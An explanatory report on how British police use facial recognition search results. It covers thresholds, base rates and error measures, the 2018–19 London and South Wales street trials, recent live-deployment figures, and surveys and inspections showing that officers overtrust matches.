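# Police trust in facial recognition matches and the accuracy of human reviewers

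## What a police face search returns and what a match means

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. To identify an unknown person, police use it to compare a photograph of them with many stored photographs of known people, and it returns the most similar ones. British police do this routinely. In 2024, police ran 252,798 such searches after incidents, and street cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

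Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats the result of a police face search as a lead for officers to check. How much an officer should trust a match before checking it depends on how the software produced it.

### From the probe image to the investigator

Suppose a shop camera has recorded a robbery. An investigator who wants to identify the robber sends a still from the video, called the probe image, to a trained operator. The search software finds the face in the still, aligns it and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then compares that template with those of all the photographs in the gallery, the store of known faces. The main gallery for British police forces, the Police National Database, holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home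 Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system.

Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two faces are. The software ranks the gallery by score and returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list. One setting caps the number of faces on the list. The cap was 200 in that test, which the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports in full, though police lists may be shorter. The other setting is the threshold, the minimum score a face needs to be included.

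*Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Grother, 2026), shows how a threshold changes a list of eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. Without a threshold, a reviewer receives all eight. A threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top face and removes the runner-up, which scored 2.998. Grother calls a search without a threshold, where people sort through the results, "investigation". A "lights out" system applies a threshold and takes whatever passes it as the answer. British police combine a threshold with human review.

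According to the Home Office's guide for the public, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and decides whether any shows the same person. If the operator thinks one does, they pass it to the investigating officer, who checks the match again and carries on with the usual enquiries.

The searches described so far are retrospective, meaning that police run them after the event. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, which police draw up for the operation and delete afterwards. When a passer-by scores above the threshold, officers nearby receive the camera image and the watchlist photograph, compare the two and decide whether to approach. An officer must still have the ordinary grounds for arrest after an alert, as a Home Office factsheet also titled *Police use of facial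 recognition* (2025) makes clear.

Somebody wrongly flagged by a live alert is in front of the officers and can say who they are. A false retrospective match can point to anyone whose custody photograph is in the gallery. That person may have been in another city on the day of the offence, and may not learn of the search until officers arrive at the door.

### Why the score is not a probability

Each manufacturer scores comparisons on its own scale, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same man. Grother's slides show how much the scales differ, using photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the company Paravision gave the comparison 0.4118, which is a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, which is a failed match on its scale. Idemia's algorithm returned 6,803.72, which is too large to be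 a probability.

Thresholds for live facial recognition in England vary similarly. London's Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024 and Essex Police uses 55, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. People still commonly mistake these scores for probabilities. The campaign group Big Brother Watch described the output as "a probability score" while criticising officers who treat matches as proof.

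A score can be given a false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that would score at least as high. For the two strong Lennon matches in Grother's slides, that rate is below one in two million. A search of the Police National Database makes 19 million comparisons, so at a rate of one in two million, nine or ten photographs of other people would score at least as high by chance. To turn the score into the probability that this is the man, an investigator would also need to know how likely he was to be in the gallery and what else connects him with the robbery, and the software has neither piece of information.

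### How many matches are wrong

Accuracy tests report how often a search returns the right person when that person is in the gallery, and how often it returns someone else when the person is not. An investigator assessing a match needs to know what share of returned matches are wrong, which neither rate measures.

In a hypothetical example, police run 10,000 searches. The culprit is in the gallery in 4,000 of them, and the system ranks him first in 95% of those, producing 3,800 correct leads. The other 200 culprits fall below the threshold and yield no candidate. In the remaining 6,000 searches the culprit is not in the gallery, and the threshold lets a wrong candidate through in 5%, producing 300 wrong leads. Police therefore have 4,100 leads, of which 300, or about 7%, point to the wrong person, a share they could not have worked out from the 95% or the 5% alone.

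Without the threshold, the system always returns someone. The 3,800 right answers stay the same, but the 200 searches that missed the culprit and the 6,000 in which the culprit is absent from the database now each return a wrong top-ranked face. The same software and photographs therefore produce 6,200 wrong faces in 10,000 searches.

The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of searches in which the culprit is in the gallery, *d* the share of those that return him, and *f* the share of the other searches that return somebody else. The proportion of leads that are wrong is then

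(1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

With *d* and *f* as in the example, the share of leads that are wrong depends heavily on *p*. It is about 1% if 80% of culprits are in the gallery and 32% if only 10% are. Police can hardly know *p*, because they cannot tell from an unsolved case whether the culprit was ever in the gallery. It may be low. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 leads from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, about 2%, although poor images and cautious reviewers, as well as absent culprits, could partly explain the low rate.

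The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind the Police National Database on a gallery of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table repeats the same sum using the laboratory's two rates at five thresholds and the invented mix of 4,000 culprits in the gallery and 6,000 outside it.

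| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong candidate returned | Right leads | Wrong leads | Share of leads wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 3,676 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 3,896 | 12 | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3,960 | 162 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3,980 | 786 | 16% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 3,992 | 1,956 | 33% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one gives police 316 more right leads and 1,956 more wrong ones. The test conditions were also favourable. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while a still from a shop camera may be neither. The national gallery is also about a hundred times larger than the test's, with that many more chances of a lookalike.

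The averages also hide differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory found that searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a wrong candidate 9.9% of the time for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. With the same invented mix, about 13% of the leads from probe images of Black women would be wrong, while almost none of the leads from images of white women would be.

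A force's threshold is a policy choice, and British police have changed theirs under pressure. After the laboratory's results reached police chiefs in 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold on the national database. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council soon reversed the change. The two percentages don't show how many of the lost candidates were culprits and how many were lookalikes.

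The council and the Home Office declined to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office says that at the police setting, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below did that well, so the police setting is probably in the part of the table where wrong leads start to increase.

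Commercial claims need the same care. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that an algorithm from Keyless put the right person first in 99.93% of searches. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. The test had no threshold, so a search for anyone else would also return a face. Error rates also depend on the denominator. POST gives the false positive rate for the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 as 0.0003%, or roughly one face in 330,000. Over the same period, 10 of the force's 2,077 alerts were false, or about one in 200. An officer looking at an alert needs the second rate, which is still very good.

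### What a human check can add

The reviewer is supposed to catch the wrong faces, but people are worse at this than they tend to expect. Most people easily recognise a friend, even in a bad photograph, but it is much harder to decide whether two images show the same stranger, a task called unfamiliar face matching. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average person gets 10–30% of these decisions wrong, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from almost perfect to barely better than guessing. In an article the University of Reading republished in 2026, psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray put the error rates on two standard tests as high as 32.5% and 34%.

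Suppose the invented system has a reviewer who misjudges 20% of the right faces and 20% of the wrong ones. Without a threshold, this reviewer rejects 4,960 of the 6,200 wrong faces and accepts the other 1,240, but also rejects 760 of the 3,800 right ones. The share of accepted matches that are wrong falls from 62% to 29%. With the threshold, it falls from 7% to about 2%. The check is therefore well worth having, but the quality of the remaining leads still depends heavily on what the software passed to the reviewer. The error rate in real searches is probably higher than 20%, because a search returns the closest lookalikes out of 19 million photographs, which the standard tests do not use.

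### Intelligence and evidence

British police treat a face search result as intelligence, meaning information used to guide an investigation, and not as evidence that can support a case against someone in court. The Home Office's *Summary* classifies results this way and requires investigators to seek corroboration before they act on a match. The US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security recommend in joint guidance that police use a result only as a lead, and never as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the American standard for an arrest.

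Corroboration has to come from evidence other than the face search, such as a fingerprint, the location of a phone, or stolen goods in a flat. A second officer's agreement that the photographs look alike is not corroboration, because that officer is looking at the same resemblance as the first. The software chose that face out of millions because it resembles the probe image, so even an innocent candidate will resemble it.

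Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

### Overtrust, automation bias and how to measure them

Overtrust is believing or relying on a result more than its accuracy under the conditions of the search justifies. An officer who thinks "the top face is probably him" is right to think so in the invented system with a threshold, where 93% of leads are correct, but is overtrusting the result in the system without one, where 38% of top-ranked faces are correct.

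Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own examination should have led to a different conclusion. For example, a reviewer who would otherwise have judged two faces to be different people calls them the same because the software ranked the pair first. Overtrust can occur without automation bias. Photographs of two different men may look so alike that a careful examination supports the match, and the officer's error is then to arrest on likeness alone. A reviewer who accepts a wrong face may also show neither automation bias nor overtrust, since people make that mistake even when no machine is involved.

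Asking officers what they believe is the easiest way to look for overtrust. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports on a Home Office survey of 779 Police National Database users. About a third either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure. The survey cannot show what these officers do with a match when they are busy, and only 13% of eligible users responded.

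Experiments measure behaviour instead. Researchers show people pairs of faces with and without a machine's verdict, or with verdicts that differ, and count how often the decision changes. Only the verdict differs, so it must have caused the change. A changed decision is not necessarily a mistake, since it is sensible to follow a system that is more accurate than oneself. Carragher and colleagues asked participants about their trust and also gave them the verdicts of a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Participants who trusted the system more improved more, so distrust left some of them less accurate than they could have been. The weakness of such experiments is that they are unlike police work. The participants are often members of the public, nobody is arrested, and the researchers decide how often the machine is wrong.

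Researchers can also check whether the matches that reviewers accepted were correct. This measures how often a wrong match gets past review, which is what matters most to a person under suspicion. It does not explain why the reviewer accepted a wrong match, because a blurred image, an ordinary human slip and deference to the software all leave the same record. It also requires someone to know the truth, and in retrospective searches often nobody does. Wilding and Boffey report that by November 2025 forces had recorded no wrongful arrest from a search of the national database, but that nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. With a live alert, the person is still there, so officers can usually find out within minutes whether the match was right.

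## Street trials in London and South Wales

Street trials give the clearest field record of how well police judge facial recognition matches, because officers can ask the person flagged by a live alert to identify themselves. The Metropolitan Police ran ten such trials between 2016 and 2019, with real watchlists and real arrests. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six, held between June 2018 and February 2019 at a shopping centre in Stratford, around Leicester Square in Soho and in the centre of Romford. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, watched all six from start to finish, mostly from the control room where the alerts came in. Daragh Murray, a legal scholar, led the analysis of human rights law.

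The software raised an alert whenever a passer-by's face scored at least 0.55 against a photograph on the watchlist. Officers in the control room compared the two images and accepted the match as credible if, on the balance of probability, they showed the same person, meaning that this was more likely than not. The officers then radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and asked for proof of identity. If the person offered none, the colleagues used a mobile fingerprint scanner.

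### What happened to the 42 matches

The six trials produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were ready, and one for a person whom officers had already stopped that afternoon. Of the remaining 42, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They stopped 22 of the 26 people and lost the other four in the crowd. The match was correct for eight of the people stopped and wrong for 14.

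| Trial | Watchlist size | Matches | Rejected | Accepted | Lost in crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
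| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 42 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Of the matches that officers accepted and then checked, 64% were wrong. This figure reflects the performance of both the software and the officers, because the software sent faces to the control room and the officers decided which of them led to a stop. The figure would have been lower if the software had sent fewer wrong faces or the officers had rejected more of them.

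The officers' review removed at most about half of the software's wrong matches. This estimate generously assumes that all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, and it leaves out the four people lost in the crowd. On that basis, the software sent officers 38 matches, of which eight were right and 30 were wrong. Officers rejected 16 of the wrong matches and accepted the other 14, which raised the share of right matches from 21% to 36%, a useful improvement. If any of the rejected matches were right, the officers did worse than this.

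The software's own accuracy is harder to determine, because nobody checked the identity of the people in the rejected matches. It was right in at least eight of the 42 cases (19%), and would have been right in 28 (67%) if every rejected or lost match had been correct. The press tended to report the lower figure as the system's accuracy. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described the system as 81% inaccurate, a reading that Fussey and Murray explicitly warn against. The true figure is probably nearer 19% than 67%, though, because some of the rejected matches were plainly wrong, including two that paired people of different sexes.

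Officers who strictly applied the balance of probability should have been right more than half the time, but they were right in eight of 22 cases. With so few cases, chance could explain some of the gap. If each accepted match had an even chance of being correct, there would be eight or fewer correct matches about one time in seven. A 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted matches that were wrong runs from roughly 43% to 80%.

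Officers accepted the first seven matches, six of which were wrong, and first rejected one midway through the third trial. From then on they rejected 16 of 35. Of the 15 later matches they accepted and managed to check, eight were wrong. Officers seem to have learned to doubt the system, but the watchlists and cameras also changed over the same months, so experience may not fully explain the change.

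Arrests are a poor guide to whether a match was right. At the first Soho trial, officers stopped a person who was not the one on the watchlist, but soon arrested them because a fingerprint scan showed that the police wanted them for something else. In Romford, a correct match led to no arrest because the watchlist was out of date and the police no longer wanted the person.

### What the officers might have noticed

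Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for the Soho and Romford alerts, which include 17 of the 22 checked matches. All six checked matches that scored 0.61 or more were correct. Of the 11 that scored 0.60 or less, only two were correct. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops in this group, but also two correct ones.

Seventeen cases are too few to set a threshold, and a good one is easy to find in hindsight. But the scores evidently contained information that officers missed when they examined the matches themselves. It would have been sensible for an officer to trust a match scoring 0.68 more than one scoring 0.56. The mistake was to treat every match above 0.55 as probably right.

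The software was sometimes right when officers who had carefully compared the faces doubted it. During the second Soho trial, officers in the van were starting to think a match was wrong because the two faces differed in age. A colleague had already run out and stopped the person, who was on the watchlist. It was the only confirmed match of the day. In Romford, officers in the van rejected another match, but street officers acted on it anyway and it was correct. So at least two of the eight correct matches were ones that the officers checking the software had rejected or were leaning towards rejecting.

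Fussey and Murray do not think this justifies running after every alert. Their log shows that none of the other eight matches in Soho that day led to a confirmed identification. At a success rate of one in nine, officers who run after every alert will mostly pursue the wrong people.

### The pressure to stop someone

The study describes a "presumption to intervene", based partly on how officers settled doubts. At the second Romford trial, the working policy was to stop the person when opinion in the van was split. Officers also sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding, so that the street team had a chance to find the person in time. The team tried to make a stop every time, even when the control room later rejected the match.

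Mobile devices strengthened the tendency. In Romford, street officers carried phones that received alerts at the same time as the control room and also displayed watchlist faces that had scored below the 0.55 threshold. The force intended the phones as a second check, but street officers never refused a control-room decision to stop somebody and often overrode decisions not to. At the second Romford trial, they made the decisive choice themselves at least five times, and three of those five stops were of the wrong person.

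A second reviewer reduces mistaken stops only if both reviewers have to agree. Suppose each of two officers independently accepts half of the wrong matches. A quarter of the wrong matches then lead to a stop if both officers must accept, and three-quarters do if either can order a stop. The Romford arrangement was close to letting either officer order a stop, although the force had intended to require both to agree.

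One of the three people wrongly stopped in this way was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the match not credible.

Reviewers had little time to check matches throughout the trials. In Stratford, the street team stood almost underneath the cameras, so a person would walk past them within seconds of an alert. Placing the team further away would have given reviewers longer to think but made it easier to lose people. At Leicester Square, the radios and tablets failed, and an officer went after a man on foot having barely had time to compare his face with the watchlist image. A later comparison of the images showed that the person on the watchlist had facial moles, which the man did not, and eyes of a different colour.

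These stops do not prove that the officers believed the matches. A stop takes a few minutes, while letting a wanted violent offender walk away could have far more serious consequences. An officer might have thought a match only 30% likely to be right and still have decided to ask. Fussey and Murray recorded what officers did but not how confident they were, so their figures do not distinguish officers who believed a match from those who were willing to act on a weak one. They think the rights of the people stopped should count for more than the convenience of intercepting them, and that police should arrange cameras and officers to leave time for a proper decision.

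Still, some officers thought highly of the software. Officers were told at briefings never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but at the June 2018 briefing an officer also told colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Fussey and Murray found such overconfidence mostly at the early trials, which fits the run of seven accepted matches.

### How an alert changes the way an officer looks

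*'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes (*British Journal of Criminology*, 2021), examines these decisions and also draws on a separate study in Wales. It starts from the idea that live facial recognition changes where suspicion begins. An officer who recognises a wanted man in the street notices him unprompted and then considers whether to act. With a live alert, the software makes the first identification and the officer interprets it.

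An alert gives the officer two photographs to compare, along with a warning that somebody who may be wanted is nearby and about to disappear. The paper connects this with "bureaucratic suspicion", the sociologist David Matza's term for police attention that falls on people because they are already in police records. Everyone on a watchlist is there because the police have an interest in them, and officers extend some of that interest to a passer-by who resembles someone on the list.

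Officers in the trials sometimes considered the listed offence when deciding whether a match was credible, although it has no bearing on whether two faces are the same. Late in the day at Stratford, the only alert in ten hours linked a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. After a burst of activity in which officers lost her at first, they found her in the shopping centre, but she was the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that boredom had made the officers more eager to act on an alert.

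Similarity scores also influenced officers. South Wales Police trained its operators to ignore the scores and look at the faces, but they regularly read the scores aloud, particularly high ones. In London, a high score tipped several decisions towards a stop. Officers were relying on the system for part of their judgement, as Fussey and colleagues argue. This may also have improved some decisions, because the scores separated right from wrong matches well in Soho and Romford.

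Fussey and colleagues also argue that officers influence the software's results as much as its alerts influence officers. Police choose whom to put on the watchlist, where to park the van and how high to set the threshold, all of which affect how many incorrect matches reach a reviewer. They prefer to call the technology "assisted" facial recognition because "automated" leaves out the people involved. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had already criticised police discretion over who goes on a watchlist and where cameras go. Fussey and colleagues add a third kind of discretion, the decision to accept a match.

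Neither trial can establish that the whole pattern was automation bias, because nobody tested how the officers would have judged the same faces without an alert.

### More scepticism in South Wales

*An evaluation of South Wales Police's use of automated facial recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covers the force's use of the technology from May 2017 to March 2018. Researchers spent 35 hours watching operators at seven deployments. The force paid for the evaluation, whereas Fussey and Murray had outside funding.

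The first deployment took place around the Champions League final in Cardiff. The police had gathered watchlist photographs from several European forces. Some had been taken during surveillance and showed the subjects squinting or turning away. The software raised 2,632 alerts over four days, and operators accepted 78 of them, or 3%. According to Fussey and colleagues, the operators grew bored and frustrated by the repeated low-scoring false matches.

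The force then improved its photographs, changed the algorithm and eventually raised the threshold to 0.59. The remaining deployments listed in the 2021 article produced 268 alerts. Operators accepted 80 of them, or 30%, compared with 62% in London. Acceptance ranged from all six alerts at a Liam Gallagher concert to none of the five at a Stereophonics concert.

Operators' trust in the system seems to have depended on their experience with it. One became visibly frustrated when his van produced no correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests, and he began to trust the system less. In London, disagreements between reviewers always ended in a decision to stop the person, but in South Wales they did not always do so. A plausible reason is that the Welsh operators had seen hundreds of wrong alerts, while the London officers had seen only a handful and so had little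 chance to learn that the system makes mistakes.

Habits from other equipment also caused problems. One officer who was used to ordinary CCTV zoomed the camera out to take in more of the street, which overloaded the computer and stopped it from detecting faces.

The Welsh figures do not measure how often operators were right, however, because the evaluation counted a match as a true positive if the operator accepted it and a false positive if the operator rejected it. A wrong match that the operator accepted therefore counted as a true positive. Fussey and Murray applied this definition to the London results. The false positive rate would be 38%, from the 16 rejected matches, and the 14 people whom officers wrongly stopped would all count as true positives.

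The same caution applies to the improvement reported at the time. Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving but in-the-wild results lag* gave confirmed match rates of 26% and 22%, against 76% in a small field trial. The evaluators were more favourable overall than these figures might suggest, writing in The Conversation's *How facial recognition technology aids police* that the technology had helped police identify suspects they probably would not otherwise have found.

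### How the police replied, and how much weight the trials bear

The two forces reacted very differently to the evaluations of their trials. Richard Lewis of South Wales Police said the Welsh evaluation gave a "balanced perspective", according to the BBC's *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*. The Metropolitan Police saw a draft of the London report and declined its right of reply, but Thompson reported that the force attacked the findings when the report came out. It cannot have been disputing the basic counts, since Fussey and Murray had checked every stop against the records of the force's own technical team.

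Much of the argument was over how to calculate the error rate. Campaigners divided the number of wrong alerts by the total number of alerts, which gave very high rates. People who evaluate the technology preferred to divide it by the number of faces scanned, which gave very low rates.

The London study is strong evidence that these officers, in these conditions, accepted a large share of the incorrect matches they saw. It is weak evidence about any precise error rate because it covers only 22 stops, and even weaker evidence about police today because the software was several generations older than what police now use. Some officers were new to the task, and the force was trying to prove that the technology worked, which gave the officers a reason to want matches to be right. An academic was also in the room, which may have made the officers more careful than usual. If so, ordinary practice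 was worse.

### Live alerts in 2025 and 2026

Police in Western Australia have since run a much larger trial, modelled on British practice and using software from NEC, which also supplied the London and Welsh trials. Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, according to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%.

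That rate is nine divided by the number of faces scanned, and it is useful to somebody deciding whether to walk past the cameras. An officer needs to know nine divided by the number of alerts, which is 3.1%, or about one alert in 32. This second rate is more than 4,700 times the first because it leaves out the 1.38 million people who raised no alert.

Dividing wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned can make almost any system look accurate. A system that never raised an alert would score 100% on this measure without catching anybody. The London trials ran for about 50 hours. At 2,000 faces an hour, a modest guess for busy streets, the cameras would have scanned 100,000 faces. Even 30 wrong alerts would then be an error rate of 0.03%, and police could have called the system 99.97% accurate even though its alerts led them to stop the wrong person nearly two times in three. Biometric Update's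 *Essex police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives a real example of such a figure, an accuracy of 99.9997%.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 people and raised 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces. Elsewhere they raised about one for every 4,200. If the software wrongly flags people at the same rate everywhere, about one in ten of the alerts at the show would have been wrong. Officers should therefore be more doubtful of an alert in a crowd where few people on the watchlist are likely to appear, even when the software and threshold are the same.

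British figures are better than the Australian ones. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after live deployments in the year to September 2025. About one in 200 of the force's alerts was false, and none of the arrests followed a false alert. In all of 2025, the force counted 12 false alerts from more than three million faces, according to its 2026 statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The South West Londoner calculated from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of the force's total in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

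A smaller Home Office test produced no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. It scanned about 7,500 faces at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, with a threshold of 0.64, and led to two interventions, which are too few to show much about reliability. The test's target was a false alert rate of no more than 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of faces, a force that scanned three million people could raise 3,000 false alerts and still meet the target. That is more than all the alerts, right and wrong, that the Metropolitan Police received in its reporting year.

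An officer who believes a live alert in London today is therefore much more likely to be right than one who did so in 2018. Even if every unchecked match in the observed trials had been right, a third of all alerts would have been wrong, compared with about one in 200 now. Better algorithms and a higher threshold probably account for most of the improvement.

There is little sign that the officers' review improved as much. Of the 10 people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. If officers let all four pass because they noticed the mistake, their review caught 40% of the false matches, compared with at most 53% in the 2018–19 trials. Ten cases are far too few to show a decline, but they don't suggest that officers have become good at spotting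 false matches.

When alerts are this accurate, asking officers to be more sceptical about the photographs might do more harm than good. Of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts, 10 were wrong. A reviewer who misjudges one pair of faces in five would correctly reject eight of those 10, but would also reject about 413 of the correct alerts. It would make more sense to let most alerts lead to a conversation and to put the effort into checking who the person is.

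Checking a person's identity after an alert corrects a false match only if officers accept the result. The South West Londoner reported that after a false alert in London, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. The documents were better evidence than the match, but the officers kept acting as if the match might outweigh them. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct alerts may find a wrong one especially hard to dismiss, and a falling error rate does not remove that risk.

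The BBC reported that eight of the 10 people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were Black. The error rate for Black people cannot be calculated without knowing how many walked past the cameras, but the imbalance is large enough to need explaining.

Nearly all of these recent figures come from the police. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a campaign group, complains that the public has very little audited data from live deployments, and Western Australia's evaluation of its trial will be internal. An outside check would need to track what happened after each alert, as Fussey and Murray did. If a flagged person leaves before officers reach them, nobody finds out whether the software was right. A force that counts such alerts as correct will report too few errors.

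## What British officers believe about a match

An investigator with a retrospective match may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether it was right, and must decide in the meantime how much to trust it. In November 2026, the Home Office published a survey of people who use the Police National Database, and HMICFRS published an inspection of retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. Many users surveyed misunderstood the legal status of a match, and inspectors found that some investigators acted on matches without checking them enough. How accurate officers think the software is is harder to determine.

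### What database users got wrong

About a third of the survey's 779 respondents were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update.

The 779 respondents chose to answer, and the other 87% of eligible users did not, so the uncertainty is larger than the margin of about three percentage points that a random sample would have. The share of eligible users who were wrong or unsure about the law could range from about 4%, if everyone who ignored the survey knew it, to about 91%, if none of them did, though neither extreme is believable. People with an interest in facial recognition were probably more likely to reply and also more likely to know the rules, in which case the true share is above a third. But users who were annoyed about a lack of training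 may have been especially keen to say so, which would have the opposite effect.

The percentages don't establish that officers get the law wrong because they lack recent training. Since 65% of respondents recalled no recent training and 67% answered the legal question correctly, at least 32% did both. So at least about half of those who recalled no recent training still knew that a match is not evidence. Nearly all the mistaken or unsure answers could even have come from people who did remember some training.

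The Home Office's *Summary* of the database test, published in December 2025, says that all users of the database receive training from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. It also says that police reissued and promoted their guidance after the test. The survey does not necessarily contradict this, because someone who took the course in 2019 and received an email reminder last year could truthfully report no recent training. But that person would have learned on older software, because the Home Office upgraded the database's face search in 2021.

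Training for live facial recognition has similar gaps. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found that the Metropolitan Police did not refresh this training or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

### Why a legal mistake is not an estimate of accuracy

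An officer could get the Home Office's legal question wrong and still be cautious about the software, for example by believing that one match in ten is wrong but that a court would accept a match as identification. A colleague who knows that a match is only intelligence would get the question right, but would still overtrust every match if they thought the software never made mistakes.

An officer who is cautious about the software's accuracy but thinks a match is enough evidence may do more harm than one who trusts the software but knows that a match is not evidence. The second officer has to look for something else, such as a phone record, which can clear an innocent person. The first has no legal reason to keep looking. The survey result is therefore worrying even if every respondent had a realistic idea of the error rate.

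The way people in authority talk about facial recognition could easily mislead officers. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, called it "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching", as the technology news site DIGIT reported, and courts accept DNA evidence. Kathryn Stone, an inspector of constabulary, said in HMICFRS's announcement of the inspection report that officers "no longer need to compare images manually". She also insisted on human judgement, so she presumably meant that they no longer have to search through albums of suspects. But a busy officer could take her to mean that they no longer have to compare the faces by eye, which the Home Office requires both the operator and the investigator to do.

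The campaign group Big Brother Watch also blurred the difference between legal status and accuracy when it summarised the inspection as finding that some officers treated the software's scores as "entirely accurate". That would be direct evidence of overtrust. The passages quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* support the narrower claim that some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence" or that they had to make further enquiries. An officer can make that mistake without thinking the software is infallible.

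### Inexperienced investigators and weak checks

The Home Office surveyed people with access to the national database, but the investigators who decide whether to arrest somebody often lack that access. These investigators may have had no training in face searches, since the existing courses and guidance are mostly for operators. Confusion could therefore be more common among them than among the people surveyed.

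LBC reported that the inspection found more experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match and the need to corroborate it, while less experienced ones often had a weaker understanding. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request a search, according to Biometric Update.

This combination means that the share of officers who misunderstand a match can be lower than the share of searches they handle. In a hypothetical force, 50 experienced investigators each request one search a month and 50 inexperienced investigators each request three. If 10% of the experienced group and half of the inexperienced group misunderstand a match, those who misunderstand it are 30% of the investigators but request 40% of the searches.

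Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspection report as saying that some investigators "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries before acting on potential matches". This describes what investigators did, so it is closer to a measure of overtrust than the answer to a legal question is. Overtrust is not the only possible explanation, though, because an investigator with thirty open cases might doubt a match and still skip the phone records for lack of time.

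The inspectors' clearest finding on overtrust is that, in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action because of it. There could be many more cases than the known ones. British police make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year. If officers relied too heavily on the result of one search in a thousand, there would be about 300 cases a year, yet someone who read 300 randomly chosen files would probably find none. The inspectors also could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

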